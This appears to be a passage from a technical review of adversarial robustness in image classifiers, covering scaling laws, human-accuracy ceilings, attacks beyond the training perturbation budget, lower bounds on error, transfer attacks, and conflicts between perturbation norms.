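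With high-quality images, the number of parameters and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. For ten times the computation, the optimum under the formula is about 3 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. Adding low-quality images helps less, so with them the number of parameters should grow faster than the number of images. A separate fit to the set with the worst images gives 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as many images.

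According to this analysis, the previous record-holder, a WideResNet with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. It classified 70.69% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters. Because this network was less than a third of the size, it could process more than three times as many images, and it reached 71.59%. The larger network would probably have improved with more images too, but processing them would have required more computation. The formula cannot describe the separate case of networks that become less robust as they grow on the same data, because its first term always falls as $N$ rises.

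The optimum is also quite flat. A network of half the recommended size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss. Within the range tested, a designer can therefore replace a good deal of capacity with training data, and the smaller network takes less computation to run once training is over. But if a network is small enough, the term $A/N^\alpha$ alone exceeds the target loss, and no amount of data will make up the difference.

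Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a larger network on 500 million images, counting repeats. It reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a record at the time. After two more years of work on generated images, this 2024 figure was still higher than the 72.03% that Huang and colleagues reported in 2026 for their best CIFAR-10 network under the same attack and budget. On ImageNet, the better of the two networks they compared reached 54.88% at 4/255. Larger networks generally do better on ImageNet too, as Singh, Croce and Hein found under AutoAttack in a 2023 study cited by Zimmerli and colleagues.

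### The predicted ceiling and human performance

The constant $E$ implies that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that the limit would be about 90% with unlimited generated images that were statistically identical to real ones. Reaching it would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which is several hundred million times the computation used for their best network and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. They concluded that progress would have to come mainly from better training methods and network designs.

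These are extrapolations far beyond the data, and the ceiling depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler curve with no constant term. For one set of high-quality images, this curve predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, while the formula with a constant predicts a loss of 0.61, which can never fall below 0.56 at any scale. Since nobody has trained a network on that scale, the experiments cannot show which curve is right.

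The human study provides separate evidence for a ceiling. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network and averaged about 64% correct. If people also classified correctly the 7,371 images that the network got right, human accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4, which served as a fourth participant, would score 85.31% on the same assumption.

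Many of the human mistakes were reasonable. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attack had left no recognisable object of the original category. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, such as seeing another animal in a picture of a horse. A budget of 8/255 is supposed to be too small to change what an image shows, but attacks on a highly robust network can apparently do so on such small photographs, and a classifier that gave the sensible answer for these images would be marked wrong.

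The human accuracy estimate of 90.46% may match the predicted ceiling partly by coincidence. The study had only three human participants, and the attack targeted the network rather than people, so the estimate does not measure human accuracy under a worst-case attack. Removing invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 percentage points, so invalid images do not explain why networks lag behind people.

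## Experiments with attacks larger than the training perturbation

Nearly all the results on network size come from attacks no larger than the training epsilon. A real attacker can exceed that limit, and according to the 2017 claim, adversarial training works less well against larger attacks.

By definition, an attacker with a larger budget can do everything a weaker attacker can, because any change that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved as a lemma that a larger budget therefore never lowers a classifier's error rate under the worst attack, or that of the best possible classifier. Only experiments can show how fast accuracy falls as the budget grows and how much of the fall better training could prevent.

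The lemma also gives a way to spot weak attacks. If measured accuracy rises as the test epsilon grows, the attack must be missing damaging changes. In Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, an undefended network classified 27.2% of images correctly under a one-step attack at 8/255 but 29.5% at 16/255. Worst-case accuracy at 16/255 cannot exceed 27.2%, so the one-step attack did not find the worst case there.

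### A sharp drop on MNIST and a slow decline on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained networks with a range of epsilons. The training epsilon was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and each network was at least as accurate against attacks with smaller epsilons as it was at that value. Accuracy fell sharply just beyond 0.3 on MNIST and more gradually beyond 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

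The shape of such a curve depends on how far the images are from the decision boundary. An image survives a given test epsilon if the network classifies it correctly and no boundary lies within that distance. A steep drop means many images have a boundary at about the same distance. The MNIST network still classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest PGD attack at 0.3, so for most images the nearest boundary that PGD could find was beyond 0.3, but only just beyond. The CIFAR-10 network already misclassified more than half of the images at 8/255. Their distances from the boundary were spread out, so each increase in epsilon caused only a few more errors.

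For most images, the boundary could have been much farther away than 0.3. Yang and colleagues found that the closest two training images of different digits were 0.737 apart, and most pairs must be farther apart than that.

The training objective does not directly optimise robustness beyond the training epsilon, because its maximum covers only changes within that limit. Suppose two networks give identical outputs within 0.3 of every training image, but one keeps the right answer out to 0.45 while the other changes its answer at 0.31. With a training epsilon of 0.3, their training losses are the same, so the objective does not favour the first. Training does reward confidence at the edge of the epsilon limit, which may push the decision boundary slightly outwards, but any robustness beyond that is accidental.

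### The thresholds that the MNIST network learns

The first layer of the MNIST network suggests why so many images fail together. Each of the three filters that the network still used had a single non-zero weight, so it did not combine neighbouring pixels at all. For a pixel of brightness $x$, it computed

$$\max(0,\; \alpha x - \beta)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants learned in training. The result is zero for any pixel darker than the threshold $\beta/\alpha$, which differs between the three filters.

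At a training epsilon of 0.3, an attacked black pixel has a brightness of at most 0.3 and an attacked white pixel at least 0.7, so any threshold between those values can tell the two apart. A threshold of 0.5 would work for every test epsilon below 0.5, but a threshold of 0.31 is enough to block every change to a black pixel that the network meets in training. At a test epsilon of 0.32, an attacker could push every black pixel in the image past the 0.31 threshold at once. Most MNIST pixels are pure black or pure white, so this protection would fail on nearly all images at about the same test epsilon and accuracy would drop sharply. Mądry and colleagues did not test whether the thresholds were responsible for the drop.

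The last layer also changed. Its biases, which make the network more or less likely to predict each digit regardless of the image, became far from uniform and followed a similar pattern in two networks trained from different random starts. Mądry and colleagues suggested that some digits are especially vulnerable to attack, and that the network learns to predict them less readily.

Colour photographs have no such gap between dark and light pixels, and Schmidt and colleagues found that fixed thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A network for photographs has to rely on features of varying strength. Protection fades gradually because a larger attack overcomes more of these features, much as it reverses more of the weak features in the linear example.

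### Drawing the training epsilon at random

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found that ImageNet networks trained on one-step attacks with a fixed epsilon became robust "only to that specific value". Mądry and colleagues' networks, in contrast, also resisted all smaller attacks. The difference probably comes from the training attack. A network can learn to recognise one-step changes of a single size, much as it does in label leaking, while PGD searches the whole perturbation budget.

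To remedy this, Kurakin and colleagues drew a new epsilon for every training image from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, cut off at 16/255. About 72% of these values are below 8/255, and half are below about 5/255. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting network and of an undefended one under the one-step attack used in training and under its many-step version.

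| Training | Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One-step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Random epsilon | One-step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary | Many-step | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Random epsilon | Many-step | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Under the one-step attack, accuracy stayed almost constant across an eightfold range of budgets. Against the many-step attack, the network gained little, and under a many-step version of FGSM at 16/255, its accuracy was 23.2%, slightly below the undefended network's 25.9%. Random budgets remove the dependence on a single value of epsilon, but they cannot make up for a weak training attack. Training also never includes a change larger than 16/255, so an outer limit remains.

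### The cost of a larger training epsilon

One solution is to train at the largest epsilon the attacker might use. By the lemma, a network trained at 16/255 is at least as accurate under worst-case attacks at 8/255 as at 16/255. But it may be less accurate at 8/255 than a network trained at 8/255, because training against larger attacks also lowers clean accuracy.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured this loss of clean accuracy in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. They studied a way of altering images so that networks cannot learn from them, but for comparison they also trained networks adversarially on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, using seven-step PGD. The table shows the clean accuracy of these networks, with an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 in the first row.

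| Training epsilon | Clean accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | |
| 2/255 | 88.3% | −3.8 points |
| 4/255 | 86.4% | −1.9 points |
| 8/255 | 80.6% | −5.8 points |
| 16/255 | 60.2% | −20.4 points |

Doubling the training epsilon from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced clean accuracy by more than ten times as much as doubling it from 2/255 to 4/255. An attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The network trained at 16/255 has a robust accuracy of at most 60.2%, its clean accuracy, at any test epsilon. Liu and colleagues did not report accuracy under attack for these networks, so the table shows how much clean accuracy falls with a larger training epsilon but not how robustness changes.

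A larger network loses less clean accuracy from adversarial training. At a training epsilon of 8/255, PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' standard-width network from 92.7% to 79.4%, a loss of 13.3 points. The network with layers ten times as wide lost only 7.9 points, but its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was only about two points higher, at 45.8% compared with 43.7%.

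### Collapse to a constant answer

Training can fail completely if the training epsilon is large enough. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data for which they could calculate how much robustness was possible.

Each input has 20 features, and the two classes occupy alternating bands along every feature. Ten features have five bands, and the other ten have seven bands with wider gaps between them. The five-band features are simpler because a classifier needs fewer changes of direction to separate the classes. A classifier that used all 20 features could withstand any L2 attack smaller than about 0.62, while one that used only the ten simpler features could withstand attacks up to 0.30.

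Shah and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers using 40-step PGD. With 200 units per layer, the networks reached 100% clean and robust accuracy at training epsilons up to 0.1, but at 0.2 and above they did no better than chance (50%), even on clean inputs. With 1,000 units per layer, training succeeded up to 0.25 and failed from 0.3. Widening the layers to 2,000 units did not improve the results further.

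Networks of both sizes could represent the classifier that withstands attacks up to 0.62, so a lack of representational capacity cannot explain the failures. When training succeeded, the networks relied entirely on the simpler features. Shuffling the values of those features among the inputs reduced accuracy to 50%, while shuffling the others made no difference. Beyond 0.30, a fully robust classifier has to use the complicated features as well, and the trained networks never learned them. Extra width helped training succeed at larger budgets, but only up to 0.30.

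Training may end in a constant answer because no attack can raise the loss of a network that always gives two classes equal probability. That loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Early in training, a network has learned only weak patterns, and if the attacker can reverse them on most inputs, relying on them gives a higher loss. Each training step then reduces the network's reliance on these patterns, and the network goes back to giving both classes equal probability before it has learned anything more robust. The smallest MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, which gave the same answer for every image, may have failed for a similar reason.

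### Rising budgets and separate budgets for each image

If large attacks prevent a network from learning at the start of training, beginning with small ones should help. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, found that large perturbation budgets make the loss more sharply curved and make it harder for a network to escape a poor random start. They therefore varied the budget in cycles during training, which gave better results than a fixed budget and made training less sensitive to the learning rate.

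A schedule still ends with the same epsilon for every image, although some images are much closer to another category than others. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training*, argued that forcing a wide margin around these borderline images distorts the decision boundary and lowers clean accuracy. Their method gives each training image its own epsilon. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it recovered some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training but slightly reduced robustness, so it does not extend protection to larger attacks.

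Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) addressed larger attacks in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. At 16/255, some changes to a CIFAR-10 image are visible but leave the object recognisable, while others change what a person would see. Standard adversarial training teaches the network to predict the original label in both cases. Their method is meant to match the network's predictions to a person's judgement instead. Networks trained with it were more robust at 16/255 than those trained with standard methods, and also outperformed them at 8/255. Part of the difficulty of training at a large epsilon therefore comes from labels that no longer fit the altered images.

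### Changes that alter the true class

Some large changes to an image make its original label wrong. A network that still gives that label is then mistaken, even though a standard test would count its answer as correct. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) deliberately created such examples, using small changes that altered an image's class according to human judges but didn't alter the answers of robust networks. Some of these networks had been mathematically proven to give the same answer under any change of that size, which guaranteed the mistake. Training against ordinary adversarial examples made networks more vulnerable to these attacks.

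A larger training epsilon is therefore not always safer, even if it doesn't reduce clean accuracy. The problem can also arise at standard epsilons, where Bartoldson and colleagues judged some attacked CIFAR-10 images invalid.

Knowing these limits also helps expose false results. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an earlier study had reported 70% accuracy on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.7 but had tested its network only with FGSM. An attack within that epsilon could have turned every digit into a uniform grey square, which would have reduced the network's accuracy to about 10%.

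### A lower limit on the error of any classifier

The grey square is an extreme case of a general limit. If an attacker can turn a 3 and a 7 into the same image, every classifier must get at least one of them wrong. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) used this fact to calculate the lowest error any classifier could achieve at a given test epsilon.

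Suppose there are $n$ images of each class. Pair 3s with 7s wherever the attacker can make the two images coincide, using each image at most once, and let $m$ be the largest possible number of pairs. Each pair forces at least one error, so the error rate is at least

$$\frac{m}{2n}$$

With four 3s and four 7s, for instance, two such pairs mean at least two errors among eight images, or 25%. The limit is exact, because some classifier always achieves it. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, extends the argument from finite sets of images to probability distributions.

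For real images, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and looked for pairs from opposite classes no more than twice epsilon apart, since the attacker can move both images in such a pair to the midpoint. In the L-infinity norm, the classes were so far apart that the resulting limit on the best possible classifier was of little interest. They therefore used the L2 norm and compared the limit with the error of PGD-trained networks. The networks always had higher error than the best possible classifier, and the gap widened as the attacker's budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10.

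Robust training stopped converging above an L2 budget of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the attacker needed a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing, so the CIFAR-10 classes leave more room for robustness. Much of the accuracy lost at large budgets must therefore come from current networks and training methods rather than from an overlap between the classes.

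The true limit on accuracy for new images is likely to be lower than the calculated one. The calculation allows a classifier designed around those particular 4,000 images, and a sample contains fewer close pairs than the full range of possible images.

For two normally distributed classes like those in the earlier linear example, the limit has a simple formula. As in soft thresholding, an L-infinity attacker in effect reduces each feature's mean $\mu_j$ by epsilon, or to zero if it is smaller than epsilon. The lowest possible error is then

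$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{\sum_j \max(\mu_j - \epsilon,\, 0)^2}\right)$$

The table applies this formula to two invented data sets that are equally easy to classify when there is no attack. One has 1,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.1, and the other has a single strong feature with a mean of 3.16.

| Test epsilon | Lowest error, 1,000 weak features | Lowest error, one strong feature |
|---|---|---|
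| 0 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 0.05 | 5.7% | 0.09% |
| 0.08 | 26.4% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 50.0% | 0.11% |

With the weak features, an attack with a budget of 0.1 defeats every classifier, whatever its capacity or training, even though it changes each feature by only a tenth of the noise. With the strong feature, the same budget has little effect. Whether a budget is large therefore depends on the data. Limits that hold for every classifier are harder to derive for less convenient distributions, but *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) obtains explicit ones from the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

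### Transfer attacks at larger budgets

The sharp drop on MNIST occurred under a white-box attack, which can find a boundary just outside the training budget. An attacker limited to a substitute network does not know where that boundary is. At 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of images correctly under seven-step white-box PGD. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the PGD examples came from a separately trained copy of the same robust network, and 86.0%, close to its clean accuracy, when they came from a copy with ordinary training.

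In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested whether this protection lasts at larger budgets. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on ImageNet. The adversarially trained network came from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that uses an epsilon of 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows the success rates of four of the attacks. The first three only transfer examples from substitutes, while TREMBA also sends thousands of queries to the target and uses the responses to adjust the attack.

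| Attack | Undefended, 4/255 | Defended, 4/255 | Defended, 8/255 | Defended, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.8% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Admix | 77.9% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 15.2% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 32.7% |

Djilani and colleagues concluded that robustness does not collapse at larger budgets. At 16/255, all nine of the pure transfer attacks they tested succeeded less than 16% of the time against the defended network. White-box AutoAttack succeeded about 44% of the time against the same network at only 4/255. Quadrupling the budget did weaken protection, making the transfer attacks roughly 6 to 11 times as successful, although they started from a very low rate.

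More advanced defences also did better at large budgets. Against Swin-L, a network with 197 million parameters whose training included extensive data augmentation, the pure transfer attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time at 16/255. Size alone made little difference, as two networks of the same design, one with 89 million parameters and the other with 198 million, resisted these attacks about equally well.

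An attacker could do more damage with adversarially trained substitutes or with queries alone. The tests at larger budgets used substitutes with ordinary training. At 4/255, Djilani and colleagues also tried adversarially trained substitutes, which raised the success rate of one attack on Swin-L from 0.5% to 8.2% and of another from 1.3% to 12.6%. Square, an attack that relies only on queries, succeeded on 16% of images against the defended ResNet-50 at 4/255, more than any transfer attack. With a budget of 16/255 and twice as many queries for query-only attacks, the gap between the defended and undefended networks narrowed.

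Djilani and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which adversarial training with small perturbations failed against a transfer attack with twice the budget. The training had mainly made the network's gradients misleading, while training with larger perturbations gave real protection. How well a defence resists attacks larger than its training epsilon thus depends on whether it was truly robust to attacks within that limit.

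### Rejecting uncertain inputs

All of these defences require the classifier to label every input. A classifier that can decline to answer only needs to be uncertain about inputs with large perturbations, rather than label them correctly. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) develops this idea.

Standard adversarial training asks for a confident, correct answer right up to the edge of the budget and specifies nothing beyond it. Stutz and colleagues instead train the network to become less confident as the change grows. For a change $\delta$ within the training epsilon, the target probabilities mix the correct label, with weight $\lambda$, and an equal probability for every category, with weight $1 - \lambda$, where

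$$\lambda = \left(1 - \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)^{10}$$

With ten categories, the target probability for the correct label is 100% on a clean image, about 41% for a change of a tenth of epsilon, and about 10% for a change of half of epsilon, which is no better than guessing. The network has already reached maximum uncertainty at epsilon, and it can remain uncertain for larger changes. After training, the designer sets a confidence threshold that nearly all correctly classified clean images meet, and the system rejects any input whose confidence is lower.

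Stutz and colleagues trained their network only on L-infinity attacks of one size, but found that it resisted larger ones better and had higher clean accuracy than a network with standard adversarial training. They needed to test it with attacks designed to produce confident mistakes, because an ordinary attack may stop at a wrong answer that the classifier would reject anyway.

Rejection also avoids the lower limit on error. When an attacker turns a 3 and a 7 into the same image, a classifier that must answer gets one of them wrong, but a classifier that rejects the image makes no error on either. It still fails to recognise the digit, so an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working succeeds. This may be acceptable for a malware scanner that can send doubtful files to an analyst, but rejection is much less useful for a system that must act at once on every input.

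## Attacks of a different kind: other norms and real malware

An attacker does not need a larger budget to make changes that a network was not trained on, because a different kind of change is enough. For example, if the network was trained on slight changes to all 784 pixels of a digit, the attacker can turn ten pixels from black to white. Malware authors are not limited by a norm and can make any change that leaves their program working.

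### How far protection carries from one norm to another

The set of changes that a budget allows is called a norm ball. With two features, the L-infinity ball is a square, the L2 ball is a circle that touches its sides, and the L1 ball is a diamond inside the circle. A network that resists every L-infinity attack up to some epsilon therefore also resists every L2 and L1 attack up to the same epsilon. The reverse does not hold, because the corners of the square lie outside the circle. The corners are 1.4 times epsilon from the centre with two features, and 28 times epsilon with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

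*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) used MNIST budgets of 0.3 in L-infinity, 2 in L2 and 10 in L1. The table shows what perfect resistance to attacks within each budget would guarantee in the other norms.

| Resists every attack up to | L-infinity guarantee | L2 guarantee | L1 guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in L-infinity | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
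| 2 in L2 | 0.07 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 in L1 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 10 |

An L2 budget of 2 lets the attacker turn four black pixels white, and resistance to L-infinity attacks of 0.3 guarantees nothing against that.

Networks trained on attacks in one norm often resist larger attacks in another than geometry guarantees. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on L1 attacks with a budget of 2,000/255, which guarantees protection only up to about 0.65/255 in L-infinity. It still classified 53.4% of images correctly under L-infinity attacks of 4/255, compared with 71.0% for a network trained on those attacks. The L-infinity network was poorly protected against L1 attacks, and its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between the two attacks for each image.

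### A proof that two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that on some data no classifier can resist both L-infinity and L1 attacks. They used the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones, for example 10,000. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.08 can reverse the weak features but can barely change the strong one. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but can shift the sum of the weak features, whose average size is 400, by only 2.

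A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists the L-infinity attacker, and one that uses only the weak features resists the L1 attacker, but no classifier resists both. The L1 attacker can flip the strong feature of a positive input, and the L-infinity attacker can raise every weak feature of a negative input by 0.08. Both altered inputs then have a strong feature that is usually −1 and weak features that lean towards +1, and no statistical test could tell them apart. Whatever label the classifier gives is wrong for one of them. The same happens with the classes swapped, so the error rates under the two attacks add up to at least 100%. Their average is therefore at least 50%, which a classifier could achieve by always giving the same answer.

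Extra capacity cannot help here, because the proof covers every classifier. The conflict arises because the two attackers can change different features, and it does not require a large epsilon. Demontis and colleagues had already found such a conflict between dual norms, but only for linear classifiers.

A similar theorem covers small rotations and shifts of an image. If the features form a grid, shifting the image by up to three pixels each way can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions. A classifier can ignore all those positions and rely on the weak features, but then an L-infinity attack defeats it. With $N$ possible positions, the average error under the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledged that real images are far more complicated than this model, so the theorems show only that such conflicts are possible.

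### Training on several attacks at once

Their experiments tested how much of this conflict appears on real images, using two extensions of adversarial training. Both run every attack on each training image, but the "max" strategy trains only on the most damaging result, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

The table shows accuracy when the attacker can choose the more damaging of two attacks for each image. The last row is the accuracy one network could reach if it matched separately trained specialists and the two goals did not conflict.

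| Training | MNIST, L-infinity or rotation | CIFAR-10, L-infinity or L1 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity or rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 0.2% | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 0.0% | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, "avg" | 82.9% | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, "max" | 83.8% | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| No conflict | 91.4% | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Leaving an attack out of training did far more damage than any conflict between attacks, since combining them lowered accuracy by only 5 to 8 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on two attacks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they were large enough to fit both. They fell short only on new images, perhaps because they memorised examples for which they learned no feature that survived both attacks.

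Training an MNIST network on L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks together was much less successful. The network seemed to resist L1 and L2 attacks that follow the gradient, but attacks that need no gradient reduced its accuracy to about 50%. The cause was the kind of brightness threshold that Mądry and colleagues had found in their MNIST network. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a dark pixel past the threshold, but PGD doesn't find this change because the gradient is zero below the threshold.

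PGD training had therefore made the network's weakness hard for PGD to find, much as one-step training does for FGSM. The L-infinity network even had a lower loss under gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks than networks trained on those attacks, although it was actually much less robust in those norms. Resisting a many-step attack is reliable evidence of robustness only if the attack can find the damaging changes in the norm being tested.

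### Mixing attacks, and attacks that do not conflict

An attacker can also combine two kinds of change in one image. Suppose the attacker spends a share $\beta$ of the full strength on a change in one norm and the rest on a change in another. Against a linear classifier, the margin falls by at most

$$\beta\,\epsilon_1\|w\|_{*1} + (1-\beta)\,\epsilon_2\|w\|_{*2}$$

where each norm of the weights is the dual of the corresponding attack norm. This is a weighted average of what the two attacks achieve separately, so it can't exceed the stronger one. Tramèr and Boneh found that neural networks behaved similarly. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

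Rotations behave differently. Mixing a partial rotation with a partial L-infinity change reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Both networks had trained on each kind of attack, but never on the two combined. A list of separate attacks can therefore omit combinations stronger than any attack on it.

A network can sometimes be trained against many attacks at once with little loss of robustness to each. Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms*, studied 24 physical transformations, including rotation, blur, noise, changes of brightness, snow and fog. For each transformation, the attacker tried 50 random settings and kept the most damaging. These attacks reduced an ImageNet network's accuracy from 68.4% to an average of 21.4%. Training a network on all the transformations, with one chosen at random for each image, raised the average to 50.0% without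 reducing accuracy on unaltered images. The network resisted each transformation about as well as a network trained on that one alone.

A very weak training attack was enough here. Applying one random setting to each image worked about as well as searching for the worst of ten, and took a sixth of the computation. A rotation has only one or two settings, while an L-infinity attacker can adjust every pixel separately. Sehwag and colleagues suggested that networks can learn all 24 transformations at once because they can represent very complicated functions, but did not test this by varying the network's size. Their test attack was only a random search, but a network trained on a single transformation was still vulnerable to many of the others, especially those of a different type.

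### Attacks that the designer did not foresee

A designer can't train on attacks that nobody has thought of. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) measured how well existing defences cope with such attacks by keeping six attacks out of training. One was an L1 attack and another warped the image. The other four optimised artificial fog, artificial snow, a striped noise pattern, and changes to the image's JPEG encoding.

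A network's score is its total accuracy across six attack strengths, as a percentage of the total for the best networks trained against the same attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as if its designer had known about the attack. The table gives results for 100 ImageNet categories, with budgets on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | L2 score | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
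|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity 8 and L2 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Adversarial training tripled the average score against attacks it never included, but a larger training epsilon eventually lowered that score. As epsilon increased from 4 to 16, the L-infinity score rose from 72.1 to 89.1 while the score against unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Someone who tested only with L-infinity attacks would have picked one of the networks that scored worst against the other attacks.

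L2 training gave better all-round protection, probably because its budget also covers many L-infinity changes. These images have 150,528 colour values, whose square root is 388, so an L2 budget of 2,400 contains every L-infinity change up to about 6.2, whereas an L-infinity budget of 8 is only guaranteed to contain L2 changes up to 8. This may also explain why training on both norms, which took twice the computation, added almost nothing to L2 training. The L2 attack already covered most of the changes that the L-infinity attack made.

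Even the best average, 50.9 from a joint network with larger budgets, was far below the scores above 80 that networks reached when trained on the attack used to test them. Results also depended on the strength of the test. One L2-trained network appeared to resist warping well when the distortions were small, but tests with larger distortions showed that little of its robustness had carried over.

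### Larger models and a harder set of tests

In 2023, a greatly expanded version of the same paper by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced these tests with eight main attacks from a collection of 19. The new attacks include overlaying coloured polygons, pixelating parts of the picture and drawing a wood-grain pattern over it. Each attack uses PGD to adjust the settings of the distortion, and a study with human participants checked that the objects stayed recognisable. The score is now the average accuracy across the eight attacks.

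An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6% against these attacks on ImageNet. L-infinity training at 8/255 raised the score to 10.0%, and L2 training raised it to 13.9%. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer and larger network without adversarial training, scored 19.2%, although it classified none of the test images correctly under an L-infinity attack of 4/255. A network can therefore score fairly well against these attacks without being robust to norm-bounded ones.

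The two routes protect against different things, as a comparison of four of the attacks shows.

| Network | JPEG | Snow | Warping | Polygons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity training at 4/255 | 39.0% | 30.2% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 0.0% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% |

L-infinity training helped most against the JPEG attack, which, like an L-infinity attack, spreads many small changes over the whole image. The L-infinity-trained network had almost no resistance to bold polygons, which are nothing like the attack used in training.

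Larger models did better against unforeseen attacks. Without adversarial training, ConvNeXt-V2 scored 9.8% with 28.6 million parameters and 19.1% with 198 million. But the earlier version of the design, which lacks V2's self-supervised pretraining and extra normalisation layer, scored only 10.6% with 198 million. Better training and design therefore raised the score about as much as a sevenfold increase in size. DINOv2, a large model that also used self-supervised pretraining, scored highest, at 27.7%. Even at that score, an attacker free to choose any method would usually succeed.

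### Remedies for a mismatch between norms

One group of remedies widens the set of perturbations used in training. A designer can average the loss over several norms, train on the norm that gives the highest loss, or pick a norm at random for each batch. Another method tries several norms at every step of the attack and takes the step that raises the loss most, so a single attack searches all of them.

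Perceptual adversarial training replaces the norm with an estimate of how different two images look to a person, which it computes by comparing a classifier's internal activity on the two images. The training attack may make any change that keeps this estimate small, whether it affects many pixels slightly or a few strongly. Kaufmann and colleagues found that this raised the score on 100 ImageNet categories to 26.2%, from 22.6% for the best network trained on a norm. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised it to 29.5%.

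Combining L-infinity training with PixMix, which varies the training images without using an attacker, produced larger gains on CIFAR-10. At a training epsilon of 4/255, the score rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and clean accuracy rose by two points. PixMix alone scored only 15.0%, so the two methods appear to protect against different weaknesses. Training on 50 million generated images gave scores of about 51%, which suggests that extra data helps outside the training budget as well as within it.

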